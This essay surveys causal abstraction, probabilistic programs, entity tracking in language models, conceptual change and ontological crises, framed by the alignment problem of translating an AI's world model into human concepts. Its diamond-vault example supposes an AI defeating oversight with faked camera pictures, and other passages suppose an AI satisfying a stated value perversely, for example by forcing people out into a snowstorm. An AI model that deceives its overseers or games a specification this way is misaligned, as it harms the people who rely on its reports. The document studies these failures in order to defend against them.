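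*Causal Abstraction Learning based on the Semantic Embedding Principle* (D'Acunto, Zennaro and colleagues, 2025) lists what earlier learning methods needed. Each required some of the following: complete specifications of both models, known causal graphs, data from interventions, restrictions such as linear equations, or samples matched across the two models. D'Acunto and colleagues set out to avoid all these requirements. They assume only some prior knowledge of which low-level variables belong to which target variable, as when a neuroscientist knows which lobe contains each region of the brain. Their algorithms, developed for linear maps and bell-curve distributions, did well on simulated and real brain data.

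Observations alone can't establish interventional consistency. D'Acunto and colleagues note that the best solution isn't unique, and in their setting a map with all its signs reversed fits exactly as well as the original. The reversed map would translate high values as low ones and vice versa, and the data would not reveal the error. A single intervention with a known direction could show which map is correct.

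Their method also needs data from the target model. For the vault, that data would be people's judgments about where the diamond is, which are least reliable when a robber has fooled everyone. A map fitted to such judgments could become a human simulator.

In *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026) avoid this by learning the target model from low-level data alone. They assume that the low-level variables affect one another only through a few hidden factors. For example, many neurons may influence one factor, which in turn influences many other neurons. They prove that a causal model of the factors is a uniform transformation of the low-level model. If each factor also has some low-level causes and effects that it shares with no other factor, the data determine the factors up to simple relabeling.

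This is a strong result for a scientist who wants a good summary of a system, whatever concepts it uses. But the owner of the diamond needs a summary that includes where the diamond is. The factors depend on how the AI's model works, and none of them has to correspond to the diamond's location. If none does, the learned graph could perfectly predict the effects of interventions on the AI's model, and the owner still couldn't use it to find out where the diamond is.

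## Could the map aim at a program instead?

The owner cares about one particular diamond, and the building may contain any number of others. A probabilistic program can describe this in a few lines:

```
Diamonds     = the original, plus a Poisson(1) number of copies
Place(d, t)  = where somebody puts d at time t, otherwise Place(d, t-1)
CanShow(t)   = true if Place(original, t) is the vault
```

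If the AI manufactures another diamond, the program's world has one more object, and the same lines of code still apply. The program also distinguishes the original from a perfect copy, which the variable L could not do.

To use such a program as a target, we need a test for whether a map into it is correct. When both models are SCMs, that test is interventional consistency. There seems to be no accepted definition of causal abstraction for open-universe programs, but researchers have worked out parts of one for simpler kinds of models.

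### An infinite list of variables

By the equivalence theorem, a well-behaved program has the same causal implications as an SCM with an infinite list of variables, in this case one for the location of each possible diamond at each time. We could therefore write the target as such an SCM and apply the usual definition of causal abstraction, which doesn't require the list to be finite.

Geiger and colleagues do this for bubble sort, which sorts a list by going through it from left to right, swapping any neighbors that are in the wrong order, and repeating until nothing changes. The causal model has variables for every position in the list after every pass and for the comparisons in between. It covers lists of any length because unused positions have a blank value.

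For the list 3, 2, 1, the first pass gives 2, 1, 3 and the second gives 1, 2, 3. To simplify the model, Geiger and colleagues first drop the comparisons. They then merge all the passes for each position into one variable, whose value is the full history of numbers at that position. The history of the first position is 2, 1, 1, 1 and so on forever. Finally, they keep only the number on which each history settles. The resulting target model turns any unsorted list into a sorted one without representing the steps.

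*Products, Abstractions and Inclusions of Causal Spaces* (Buchholz, Park and Schölkopf, 2024) defines abstraction for a more general kind of model, called a causal space. A causal space directly specifies the probabilities that result from every intervention, without using equations, and it can have infinitely many variables or run in continuous time. A map between two causal spaces, like most maps for neural networks, gives each target variable a separate group of low-level variables. The map can also be random, so that one low-level state translates into several target states with different probabilities.

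Their example of an abstraction has four low-level variables:

```
Low-level model:   X1 = noise             X2 = noise
                   Y1 = 3·X1 + X2 + U1    Y2 = X2 + U2
Map:               X  = X1 + X2           Y  = Y1 + 2·Y2
Target model:      Y  = 3·X + noise
```

The map works because Y1 + 2·Y2 equals 3·X1 + 3·X2 plus noise. If an intervention sets X to 5, Y averages 15 however the 5 is divided between X1 and X2. If the map used Y1 + Y2 instead, Y would average 15 when X1 is 5 and X2 is 0, but 10 when X1 is 0 and X2 is 5. No target equation could give both averages. Buchholz and colleagues acknowledge that their condition is hard to meet, and that this example works only because all the noise follows bell curves.

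Unlike the positions in a list, diamonds move. The AI's model of the small vault has one variable per place (V, B and A), while the target program has one per diamond. The original and a copy could each be in any of the three places, so V would have to belong to both diamonds, but the definition allows it to belong to only one. Buchholz and colleagues have a good reason for this restriction. When a map merges and splits variables at the same time, an intervention on one low-level variable generally has no clear meaning in the target. For example, emptying the vault removes whichever diamond is there.

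A modeler could get around the restriction by making the whole arrangement of diamonds a single target variable. But then the only possible intervention would be to set the whole arrangement, so nobody could ask what would happen if only the original moved.

### Which diamond is the original?

Suppose there are two identical diamonds, the original and a copy, and each place can hold only one. The AI's variables record which places are occupied, so they have three possible states. Once the diamonds have names, there are six:

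| Occupied places in the AI's model | Possible states of the target |
|---|---|
| Vault and bag | Original in vault, copy in bag; or original in bag, copy in vault |
| Vault and abroad | Original in vault, copy abroad; or original abroad, copy in vault |
| Bag and abroad | Original in bag, copy abroad; or original abroad, copy in bag |

A function that takes only positions as input has to pick one of the two possibilities in each row, and the positions don't indicate which is right. If a robber swaps the two diamonds, the AI's variables have the same values before and after, but the owner has lost the original.

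The simplest remedy is to ignore names. The target state is then a set of objects with properties and relations, such as "there is a diamond in the vault and another in the bag". The map creates one object for each occupied place, and the number of objects can vary. This is enough for a visitor who wants to see a diamond and doesn't care which one.

Ignoring names sometimes loses nothing of interest. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (Englberger and Dhami, 2025) adapts an example from Beckers and Halpern in which a campaign can show two advertisements to 100 voters. Suppose three of the voters decide independently and share the same probability of voting yes, which the advertisements may change. If two of the three vote yes, the three possible pairs are equally likely, whichever advertisements the voters saw. We can therefore learn as much about the effect of the advertisements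 from the total as from the individual votes. But we can't tell from the total how a particular voter voted, just as we can't tell from a count of diamonds where the original is.

The other remedy is to read the history as well as the present state. Suppose somebody labels the original at the start, and at most one diamond moves per time step. The robber swaps the diamonds in three moves:

| Time | Occupied places | What must have moved | Where the original is |
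|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Vault and bag | | Vault (labeled) |
| 1 | Vault and abroad | Copy, from bag to abroad | Vault |
| 2 | Bag and abroad | Original, from vault to bag | Bag |
| 3 | Vault and bag | Copy, from abroad to vault | Bag |

A map that reads all four states indicates that the original is in the bag, but one that reads only the first and last would indicate that nothing had happened. The time steps must therefore be short enough that no two moves fall within the same step.

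Reading the history also restricts which interventions the map can translate. "Carry the diamond from the vault to the bag" is a move, so each diamond keeps its name. But do(V = 1, B = 1, A = 0) sets two places to occupied without moving anything, so it doesn't determine which diamond is where. The definition of an exact transformation already uses a list of allowed interventions, and a modeler could limit that list to moves.

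Sometimes no history is detailed enough to tell which object is which. If somebody shakes two identical diamonds in a bag and takes one out, and the AI's model didn't track them, the best answer is a probability of one half for each. The random maps that Buchholz and colleagues allow can give this answer, at least when the whole arrangement is one target variable.

A reasonable target would name the few objects that somebody cares about individually and treat the rest as a set. With ten diamonds, there are 3,628,800 ways to assign ten names to the occupied places, but only ten if just the original is named. I don't know of a definition of causal abstraction that covers such a mixture of named and unnamed objects.

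### From one program to another

If the AI's model is itself a program, we could relate the two programs directly. Computer scientists have done this since 1977 to check software, using a theory called abstract interpretation. Holtzen, Millstein and Van den Broeck (2017), in *Probabilistic Program Abstractions*, extend it to probabilities. Their running example is a program that changes a whole number x:

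```
if x < 0:  x = 0
else:      x = x + 1
```

The abstract program records only whether x is below −4 and whether x is below 3. If x starts somewhere from −4 to 2, the abstract program can't determine which branch to take, so the traditional theory allows both, and x may end up below 3 or not. The abstraction is sound, meaning it allows every result the original program can produce, so if no run of the abstract program reaches a bad state, no run of the original does either. In the example, this proves that x never ends below −4. In fact x never ends below zero, but the two recorded facts are too coarse to prove that.

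Holtzen and colleagues replace the undetermined choices with coin flips. If x is equally likely to be any of the seven numbers from −4 to 2, the abstract program takes the upper branch with probability 4/7. In the lower branch, x ends below 3 with probability 2/3. The probability that x ends below 3 is therefore 4/7 + 3/7 × 2/3 = 6/7. This is correct because only a starting value of 2 leads to 3.

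Soundness would be valuable for supervising an AI because it covers every possible run, including the one in a thousand that a clever planner might find. But Holtzen and colleagues use abstract programs that are much simpler than the diamond program. These contain only yes-or-no variables, if-statements, coin flips and conditioning, and Holtzen and colleagues leave loops for future work. Someone also has to choose the recorded facts in advance. So although the target is a program, it has a fixed, finite list of variables, like the graphs in the previous section.

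Soundness also concerns the states the two programs can reach, not what happens when somebody holds a variable fixed. This difference may be small, because abstract interpretation, as Geiger and colleagues point out, is a special case of causal abstraction in which each target variable corresponds to a single low-level variable.

*Abstracting Probabilistic Models* (Belle, 2018) uses logical rules that apply to any object of a given type. In a university database, for example, any course is easy with probability 0.7, and a student with a low IQ who takes an easy course is equally likely to get a 7, 8, 9 or 10. A more abstract model merges these grades into "ok" (7 or 8) and "good" (9 or 10), each with probability 0.5. The two models give the same answer to any question that doesn't depend on the exact grade.

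Belle's rules can also express a condition on everyone. An administrator who wants an alert if any student with a low IQ is not taking an easy course can define it in one line. That is much closer to how people state their values than a list of variables is. But Belle assumes a finite list of individuals for simplicity, so "every student" is shorthand for "student 1 and student 2 and so on" to the end of the list.

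### Checking one part at a time

A short program can describe a large world because it reuses the same few functions. If a map translated each function correctly, checking every world the functions can build might be unnecessary.

Englberger and Dhami define abstraction, roughly, by requiring that for every target variable, translating its causes and then applying the target's mechanism gives the same result as applying the low-level mechanism and then translating. They also show that an abstraction of an abstraction is itself an abstraction, so a modeler can simplify in stages. Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, develop a similar condition called component-level abstraction, in which each part of the target model has to match a particular arrangement of low-level parts. This condition is stricter than requiring the two models to agree about interventions,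 and Lorenz and Tull leave open how often ordinary examples of abstraction satisfy it.

Both definitions start from a given causal graph, and Lorenz and Tull's causal models also have finitely many values per variable. Neither paper covers parts that call themselves or models with a random number of parts. A definition for open-universe programs would need to cover both.

Wentworth, who described the pointers problem, has proposed causal models that can call one another like functions. One example is a circuit that adds two 32-bit numbers. It consists entirely of NAND gates, whose output is low only when both inputs are high:

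```
XOR(a, b):       m      = NAND(a, b)
                 result = NAND(NAND(a, m), NAND(m, b))

ADD(a, b, c):    h      = XOR(a, b)
                 sum    = XOR(h, c)
                 carry  = NAND(NAND(a, b), NAND(h, c))

for each of the 32 digits:  ADD(a's digit, b's digit, previous carry)
```

Each call makes a new copy of a causal model and sets its inputs by intervention. The variables are noisy voltages, so the circuit written out in full is an ordinary causal graph. It has 352 gates, 11 for each of 32 digits, but the definition needs only one model of a gate. If the model can also call itself, a finite definition can describe a circuit of any length.

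Wentworth argues that algorithms for learning abstractions should produce models of this kind. The world is full of repeated structures, such as cars and trees, and what somebody learns about one car mostly applies to the next. A car with a flat tire can be represented by the general model of a car with one intervention. The learner then has to find these general models and match them to things in the world.

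This argument is convincing about the best format for such knowledge, but weaker as a prediction about what an AI will learn, because engineers deliberately built the adder from identical parts. A neural network might learn 32 slightly different ways to add a digit, and a researcher would then have to check each one. Small errors also add up. If each gate independently departs from its simple description once in a thousand uses, at least one of the 352 gates does so in about 30% of additions. Checking a model with no upper limit on its size part by part therefore requires either exact parts or some way to correct errors between them.

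### Values that cover everyone

People often care about everyone in a group without having a list of its members. Suppose the people who run a building want nobody in it to come to harm. A program can express this in one line:

```
safe = true if no person p in the building has harmed(p)
```

The line covers any number of people. If 350 people come to a concert and a fire injures only the 301st, a fixed graph with slots for 300 people leaves `safe` true because it has no slot for the injured person.

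The line also doesn't depend on names. If the map mixes up two visitors or counts one twice, `safe` still has the right value. Overlooking a visitor is more serious, because the program reports that everyone is safe if the only injured person is missing from its list. The value "No more than 300 people are in the building" requires a correct count. "Everyone who came in this morning goes home tonight" requires the map to track individuals, since the numbers would also match if one visitor disappeared and a stranger walked out in their place.

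A program makes it easy to state a value for any number of people in a short formula, but the formula can still be the wrong one. The line for `safe`, for example, is true of an empty building, so an AI could satisfy it by forcing everyone out into a snowstorm.

The logic of such statements is also unfinished. Ibeling and Icard give a full set of axioms for causal claims in open-universe models, but each claim can contain only finitely many named variables. They leave claims with "somebody" or "everybody" to future work, such as "If the alarm had failed, somebody would have been harmed", which covers an unlimited number of possible people. A program can still calculate the answer in a particular case by looping over the people who are there.

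### Programs that agree until somebody intervenes

Calculating the probability that `safe` is true can take a lot of computation. With one yes-or-no fact about each person, there are about a million possible worlds for 20 people and about a trillion for 40. Belle notes that exact inference is #P-hard even with finitely many variables, meaning it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula. Finite graphs have this problem too, but inference in a program may also have to cover different numbers of people and different ways of matching them to observations.

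Sampling takes less computation, but it can miss rare disasters. If a plan harms somebody in one run out of 100,000, then 10,000 sampled runs of the program have about a 90% chance of including no harm. Supervisors would need methods that deliberately search for harmful runs.

Supervisors may also be unable to tell how a proposed target program works. No algorithm can find the direct causes in every program, so they can't always confirm that the camera's picture doesn't affect where the program places the diamond. They could require a simpler programming language in which such checks always finish, but fewer models could be written in it.

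A further difficulty is that many programs fit the same observations. Ibeling and Icard call two programs weakly equivalent if they give the same results when nobody intervenes, and equivalent if they also agree under every computable intervention. Here are two made-up programs for a building where every visitor wears a badge:

```
Program 1:   people = Poisson(40)      badges = one for each person
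Program 2:   badges = Poisson(40)      people = one for each badge
```

On ordinary days the programs produce the same numbers, but canceling a badge leaves Program 1 with one fewer badge and Program 2 with one fewer person. An AI that used Program 2 as its model of human concepts could cancel the badges of everyone in a burning room and conclude that nobody was left to be harmed.

A single experiment can rule out Program 2, although observations of ordinary days can't. Since the target is supposed to be people's own model, researchers could also ask people, who know that a visitor doesn't vanish along with the badge. Observations can also fail to rule out a wrong finite graph, as Cheryl's banana showed. The problem is worse for programs because a language that can express more models contains more wrong ones that fit the data, including some that nobody would think to test.

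### Do language models keep track of objects?

A map into a program would be easier to find if the AI's model already contained something like objects with properties. Most of the evidence on whether it does comes from language models reading short texts about things in containers.

An early study, *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021), used texts about beakers of colored liquid. The researchers trained probes to read each beaker's contents from the internal states of two models, BART and T5. They solved the naming problem by hand, using the internal states at the words that first described each beaker. They knew where those words were because every text began in the same format.

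Later work studied how models connect an object with its properties. If a text says that Box R contains a rabbit and Box S contains a sock, the model has to avoid mixing them up. Feng and Steinhardt found that models add a shared tag, or binding ID, to the internal representations of a box and its contents. In 2024, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt introduced propositional probes, which use such bindings to assemble statements about who or what has which property. In 2025, Prakash and colleagues studied how models track characters' beliefs and described a "lookback" mechanism, in which the model matches a pointer at a later word with an address at an earlier word and then retrieves the information stored there.

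Binding IDs look like the names a map would need. But a map also has to follow objects as they move, and two studies from 2026 suggest that language models do this differently than the diamond program does.

Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, tested CodeLlama-13B on texts about seven boxes. Each text listed the boxes' contents, described some changes (such as putting a watch into Box 1) and ended with an unfinished sentence about one of the boxes. If the model updated a record of every box as it processed the text, a probe at the end should be able to locate every object. For objects mentioned in the text, the probes gave the right location less than 30% of the time, where guessing would give about 12%. Probes that only had to determine whether an object was in the box mentioned in the unfinished sentence were right almost 90% of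 the time, where guessing would give 50%. The model seems to gather information about a box when the unfinished sentence mentions it, rather than keep an up-to-date list of all the boxes.

The model also handled removals differently from how the diamond program would. When somebody in the text removed an object from a box, the model marked the object as something not to mention, instead of undoing its link to that box. Tang and colleagues used this finding to predict new kinds of mistakes, which the model did make.

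Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking in large language models*, studied how language models track objects that are swapped between boxes. In their main example, Box R contains a rabbit and Box S a sock. The contents of R and S are then swapped, and the model is asked what is in R. The four Gemma and Llama models tested appeared to keep their original record of the boxes rather than rewrite it after the swap. When asked about R, the models appeared to redirect the question to S and retrieve the sock from where the text first mentioned it.

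Oh and Demberg tested this by changing where one of the Gemma models attended in the text. They took the attention pattern from a text in which the answer was in the first box and copied it into the original run, where the first box contained the rabbit. The model's score for "rabbit" rose by 6.79. In a control where only the objects differed, copying the pattern raised the score for the other text's object by 0.26. The copied pattern therefore pointed to a place in the text and did not carry the object itself. In the same model, 38 of the 672 attention heads (the components that move information between words) were enough for the model to answer 89% of questions correctly, compared with 34% for random sets of the same size.

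These results are mixed for a map into a program. The models distinguish objects and seem to record bindings in a consistent format. Tang and colleagues found that CodeLlama used mostly different attention heads for objects in the opening description and objects added later, but the information about their order passed through the same part of the model's internal representation. One rule might therefore read both kinds of object. The order of mention also provides a simple kind of name, which could distinguish two identical diamonds if the text introduces them separately.

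But there may be no single internal state that lists where everything is. A map could compute the current state from the original bindings and the later changes, but then the tracking would happen in the map, and we would learn little about the model from a good score. The map could instead combine the model's answers to separate questions about each box. In the vault, though, those answers might reflect what a person would believe after watching the video.

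These experiments used fairly small models, which had to answer immediately. A model that reasons in writing could keep a running list of the boxes in its own text, where anyone could read it. The AI in the vault, by contrast, predicts video, so no sentence introduces each diamond in turn. It would need some other way to tell two identical diamonds apart, and these experiments give no evidence about what that would be.

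## Can either formalism take in a new kind of thing?

The diamond program has room for a hundredth diamond, but people also learn things that they can't express by adding objects to the model they already have. Suppose a program describes cups of water with a function `degree`, which returns how hot a cup is. Three changes make different demands on it:

- **A new object.** Somebody fills another cup. The program calls `degree` with a new name, and no line of code changes. A finite SCM needs a spare slot for the cup.
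- **A new property.** It turns out that salt matters. Somebody has to write a function `salt` and edit every function that depends on it. An SCM needs a salt variable for each cup. In both, `degree` keeps its old meaning.
- **A new kind.** It turns out that `degree` had been doing the work of two different quantities. Somebody has to remove it, and no single function in the new program can take its place.

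New kinds can change old concepts in several ways. *Science Education as Conceptual Change* (Carey, 2000) gives examples from physics. Galileo split speed into average and instantaneous velocity, and merged Aristotle's natural and violent motion into one concept. Newton turned weight from a property of one object into a relation between objects. In a program, Newton's change gives the function `weight` a second input, so someone has to rewrite every line that calls it with only one input.

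A child can learn finer distinctions without changing the old concept. Carey (1988) points out in *Conceptual Differences Between Children and Adults* that a two-year-old may not distinguish collies from poodles, but the concept of a dog could play the same role after the child learns to. Learning that distinction is closer to adding a new property than a new kind of thing.

### One quantity becomes two

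From 1657 to 1667, a small group in Florence, the Accademia del Cimento, carried out some of the first systematic experiments with thermometers. The psychologists Marianne Wiser and Susan Carey analyzed this work in 1983. They concluded that the group's concept of "degree of heat" combined two concepts that physicists now separate, how hot a body is and how strongly it can heat other things.

The two modern quantities, heat and temperature, combine differently. If we add a cup of water at 80°F to a cup at 100°F, the amounts of heat add up, but the mixture is at 90°F, not 180°F.

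The Experimenters might instead have had both concepts and wrongly believed that heat and temperature always rise together. Smith, Carey and Wiser (1985), in *On differentiation*, explain how to tell these two cases apart. If two ideas belong to a single concept, people never apply them separately in any systematic way, never connect them to different laws, and have no beliefs about how the two are related. The Experimenters fit this description, but Joseph Black, a chemist in Glasgow in the 1750s and 1760s, did not. He explained the melting of snow by how much heat it takes and the freezing of water by its temperature, and he had laws connecting heat and temperature.

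Here is a simple reconstruction of the old model for ice and water, using the later Fahrenheit scale. The SCM covers one mixture of two equal amounts, and the program covers any number of portions of any size.

```
BEFORE
SCM       D_mix      = (D_1 + D_2) / 2
          Reading    = D_mix
          Melted     = 1 if D_mix > 32, otherwise 0

Program   degree(b)  = average degree of b's parts, weighted by amount
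          reading(b) = degree(b)
          melted(b)  = 1 if degree(b) > 32, otherwise 0
```

The new model needs a unit of heat, the amount that warms a pound of water by one degree. H is the heat per pound, measured from ice at 32°F.

```
AFTER
SCM       H_mix      = (H_1 + H_2) / 2
          T_mix      = 32 if H_mix < 144, otherwise H_mix - 112
          Reading    = T_mix
          Melted     = H_mix / 144, but at most 1

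Program   heat(b)    = total heat of b's parts
          H(b)       = heat(b) / mass(b)
          temp(b)    = 32 if H(b) < 144, otherwise H(b) - 112
          reading(b) = temp(b)
          melted(b)  = H(b) / 144, but at most 1
```

The number 144 comes from one of Black's experiments, which Fenby (1987) describes in *Heat*. Black mixed equal masses of boiling water and ice and got water at 50°F. The boiling water had cooled by 162 degrees. Warming the melted ice from 32°F to 50°F accounts for 18 of these, so the other 144 had gone into melting it. Black also hung equal masses of ice and ice-cold water in a warm room. The water warmed by 14°F an hour and the ice took ten hours to melt, which gives 140. Until then, the accepted view was that ice at its melting point needs only a tiny amount of further heat to melt.

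The Scottish doctor George Martine found that water takes about twice as long to heat up as the same volume of mercury, although the common theory predicted that water would heat up 13 or 14 times faster. Black also explained this result: different substances need different amounts of heat to warm by one degree. The new model needs one more property, heat capacity, to include this.

| Mixture | Old prediction | New prediction |
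|---|---|---|
| Equal amounts of water at 80°F and 100°F | 90°F | 90°F |
| Three pounds of water at 80°F and one at 100°F | 85°F | 85°F |
| Equal volumes of water at 100°F and mercury at 40°F | 70°F | 80°F |
| Equal masses of boiling water and ice at 32°F | 122°F | 50°F |

The mercury row assumes that mercury needs half as much heat per degree as the same volume of water.

The old predictions still hold for mixtures of a single liquid, where heat per pound and temperature rise together. If we translate T as D, we get the same result whether we intervene or translate first, as long as the only interventions allowed are mixing and warming liquid water. The translation fails for ice. Adding 100 units of heat to a pound of ice at 32°F leaves T at 32 and melts about 69% of the ice, and the old model has no state that matches this result.

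Neither formalism avoided the rewrite, although the program needs only one new definition of `temp` for any number of portions.

### Writing down a confused concept

The reconstruction makes the old concept tidier than it was. In a letter to Carey, the computer scientist John McCarthy (1983) raised a related problem. Everyone knows that a little cold water hardly changes the temperature of a lot of hot water. Predicting such mixtures takes both a quantity that grows with the amount of water and one that doesn't, so how did the Experimenters stay confused? Part of the answer may be that the old program's weighted average multiplies each portion's degree by its amount, but the product has no name and appears nowhere else in the program.

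McCarthy believed that all concepts outside mathematics are somewhat confused, so intelligent programs must be able to use such concepts and amend them later. It is hard to describe what people thought before they noticed an ambiguity without mentioning the ambiguity, and ordinary equations and functions do this badly. For example, D must have one definite value when ice melts, so whoever writes the model has to settle a question that the Experimenters never asked.

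Fuchs, D'Anna and Corni (2022), in *Entropy and the Experience of Heat*, favor the view that people learning about heat refine intuitions they already have rather than replace a faulty concept. People standing barefoot in a cold stream readily speak of cold creeping up their legs, as if it were a substance, and they also speak of how cold the water is. On this view, the split makes explicit a distinction already present in everyday speech, which might make it easier to learn. The model still needs a second quantity and a law connecting it to the first.

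Similar changes happen in childhood. Smith and colleagues gave tasks about size, weight and density to 78 children aged three to nine. They concluded that five- to seven-year-olds had one concept covering both "heavy" and "heavy for its size", while eight- and nine-year-olds had separate concepts of weight and density. A map from an AI's model to a person's may therefore have to change as the person learns.

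### Learning as a search over programs

A programming language offers one way to include future rewrites in the model. Goodman and colleagues note that a program in Church can produce other models as its output. Learning a new model is then ordinary conditioning in the outer program, which stays the same while the inner one changes. Researchers call this program induction. It scores each candidate program by simplicity and fit:

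```
P(program | data)  is proportional to  P(program) × P(data | program)
```

As a made-up example, suppose that each bit of code halves a program's prior probability, and that the one-quantity program is 100 bits long and the two-quantity program 150. Both programs predict experiments with liquid water equally well, so those experiments leave the shorter one 2^50 times more probable. If each experiment with ice is 1,024 (2^10) times more probable under the longer program, five of them make the two programs equally probable. After a sixth, the longer program is 1,024 times more probable.

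The score doesn't help find the better program. There are up to 2^150 programs of 150 bits, far too many to try, so a practical search makes small edits and usually keeps those that raise the score. But adding `heat` without the rule for melting makes the program longer without adding any new predictions. A search that accepts only improvements will reject that step and never reach the complete theory.

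In *Theory learning as stochastic search in the language of thought*, Ullman, Goodman and Tenenbaum (2012) searched for theories with a method that sometimes accepts a worse theory than the current one. Each theory was a set of logical laws, and a grammar gave shorter sets a higher prior probability. Individual runs often stayed at one theory for a long time and then improved suddenly. In one domain, where the data recorded only which objects attracted which others, the search found laws with hidden categories that corresponded to magnets and to objects that magnets attract. This result shows that a search can introduce a useful category nobody named for it, at least in a small domain with suitable building blocks.

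Newer systems use a language model to propose the code. WorldCoder, which Tang, Key and Ellis presented in 2024, writes a Python program describing its environment and revises it when predictions fail. It learned simple grid games from much less experience than standard deep reinforcement learning needed, and it could edit its code to suit a related game. PoE-World, a 2025 system by Piriyakulkij and colleagues, combines many small programs, each covering one regularity. It learned models of the Atari games Pong and Montezuma's Revenge from a few demonstrations, and a planner could use them on new levels.

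Both systems receive scenes already divided into objects, so they mostly have to learn rules for things somebody else has identified. A language model has also been trained on text about most concepts people have invented. If one of these systems wrote separate functions for heat and temperature, it might be reproducing Black's distinction rather than discovering it. The results are good evidence that computers can learn world models as code, but weak evidence that they can revise concepts the way Black did.

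### What happens to a value stated in the old terms?

Suppose the owner of an ice house, who thinks as the Experimenters did, tells an AI to keep the ice's degree of heat from rising. If the AI translates this as temperature, it can let in 143 units of heat per pound, which melts more than 99% of the ice while the thermometer still reads 32°F. The owner needed the AI to limit heat. For someone running a baby's bath, temperature would be the right translation, because a tub of warm water contains far more heat than a cup of boiling water but won't scald anyone. "Degree of heat" needs different translations for different purposes, and the old model contains no rule for choosing between them.

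McCarthy's own example was an imaginary law against attempting to bribe a public official. Courts convict people under it for twenty years before lawyers raise new defenses. One defendant didn't know that the person he offered money to was an official. Another offered money to a commissioner whose term had just expired. A third advertised for any official willing to fix a drunk-driving conviction, and perhaps no official could. The law's wording doesn't settle these cases, and the legislators may never have thought about them.

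Changing a concept can also change which things a value covers. Carey describes a four-year-old who was asked whether worms have baby worms and, after thinking for a long time, answered that they have "short worms". To this child, babies were small creatures that need bigger ones to look after them. Older children think of a baby as an animal's offspring. Someone who wished to protect all babies would leave out young worms under the first concept and include them under the second.

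### Carrying a utility function between two models

An agent has an ontological crisis when it adopts a new model in which its old goal may not be defined. For example, an agent that knows only classical physics might aim to keep a region at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If it switches to quantum physics, its new model may not contain atoms as clearly defined objects. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (De Blanc, 2011) proposes an automatic way to translate the old goal into the new model.

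De Blanc's method covers models with finitely many hidden states. In each time step, the agent acts, the state changes, and the agent observes something. A map φ assigns each state of the new model a probability distribution over states of the old one, and another map does the reverse. The value of a new state is the average of the old utility function U over the old states, weighted by those probabilities.

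An algorithm searches for the two maps that make the total disagreement between the old and new models as small as possible. It translates a state from the new model into the old one, predicts the result of an action there, translates the result back, and compares it with the new model's prediction. It makes the same comparison starting from the old model, and also measures how much the observations differ when a state is translated.

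In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four places and wants to stand at the right end. It can step left or right and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five places. The best maps from ten runs of the algorithm match the left ends to each other and the right ends to each other. The second and fourth of the five places map to the second and third of the four, and the middle place maps to each of these with a probability of about one half. The right end gets utility 1 and every other place gets 0, as one would hope.

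The same map gives a less obvious result for another goal. If the agent had wanted to stand in the third of the four places, it would now value the fourth place at 1 and the middle one at about 0.5. The compromise is reasonable, but it depends on the structure of the two models, not on why anyone wanted the agent to stand there.

Christiano and colleagues object that the method would approve of a camera that someone has tampered with. Suppose the old model of the vault has two states:

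```
safe      the camera shows a diamond      utility 1
stolen    the camera shows no diamond     utility 0
```

The new model adds a third state, in which the diamond is gone but a fake picture shows it in place. Translating this state as "stolen" makes φ predict the wrong picture. Translating it as "safe" makes the prediction correct for as long as the deception lasts, so the algorithm selects "safe" and gives the theft a utility of 1. Adding a state for tampering to the old model may not help. If the deception is perfect, events continue as a deceived person would expect, and "safe" is still the best match.

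This is a serious objection to using the method for supervision, because the method fails when the owner most needs a correct translation. Christiano and colleagues add that the objection probably wouldn't surprise de Blanc. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc, notes that it is too slow for large models, and never claims that it works in the worst case.

### Hidden variables that survive translation

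De Blanc looks for the best available map even when no good one exists. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, instead ask when a hidden variable is certain to have a translation. Suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, give the same probabilities to two observable parts of the world, X1 and X2, but explain them with different hidden variables. Alice's variable is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

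- **Mediation.** For someone who knows the variable, X1 gives no further information about X2.
- **Redundancy.** X1 alone is enough to determine the variable, and so is X2 alone.

If Bob's variable also meets the mediation condition, it determines Alice's natural latent, whatever else Bob's variable contains. This is because Bob's variable must contain all the information X1 and X2 share, which includes Alice's latent, since X1 and X2 each determine it.

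Without further assumptions, no other variable has this guarantee. Bob could use X1 itself as his hidden variable, since seeing X1 again tells someone who already knows it nothing more about X2. Alice's variable would then have to be a function of X1 and, by the same argument, of X2, which is the redundancy condition.

If a coin has an unknown bias, two flips are independent given the bias, so the bias meets the mediation condition. But it fails the redundancy condition because a single flip doesn't reveal it, so Bob's model isn't guaranteed to contain it. If X1 and X2 are instead batches of 1,000 flips, each batch gives nearly the same estimate of the bias, and the bias is approximately a natural latent.

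The theorem also holds approximately. In one of Wentworth and Lorell's examples, the translated quantity is whether a batch has more heads than tails. If every bias is equally likely beforehand, seeing one batch leaves an average uncertainty of only 0.058 bits about the majority in the other. The theorem then guarantees that knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority, compared with one bit for a fair coin flip.

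Temperature is one of their main examples. In a gas at equilibrium, we can tell the temperature from any sizable portion, and distant portions are nearly independent once we know it. We can't tell the total heat in a heap of melting ice from a handful, because two handfuls are both at 32°F even if one has melted much more than the other. If we put the ice in a perfectly insulated box and take X1 and X2 to be its state this morning and tonight, the total heat becomes a good candidate, because it stays the same while the details change. So which quantity has a guaranteed translation depends on how the agents divide up their observations.

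The agents also have to make the same predictions about X1 and X2, but they may disagree about other things. The Experimenters and Black would agree about mixtures of warm water, where "degree of heat" can translate as temperature. They would disagree about ice, so the theorem gives no guarantee there. Similarly, in the vault example, if a perfect fake is possible, the camera's picture doesn't determine where the diamond is, so the redundancy condition fails for any pair of observations that includes the picture.

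De Blanc's method doesn't cover models with an unlimited number of objects, because it needs a finite list of states. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem covers them only in part. The hidden variable can be any random variable, including the number of diamonds or their whole arrangement, but the agents must first agree on a fixed list of observables. The proven error bound also grows with the length of that list, so Wentworth and Lorell recommend treating 1,000 rolls of a die as two groups of 500. If the whole arrangement of diamonds is a natural latent, Bob's variable determines it, but the theorem doesn't provide a way to match each of Alice's diamonds with one of Bob's.
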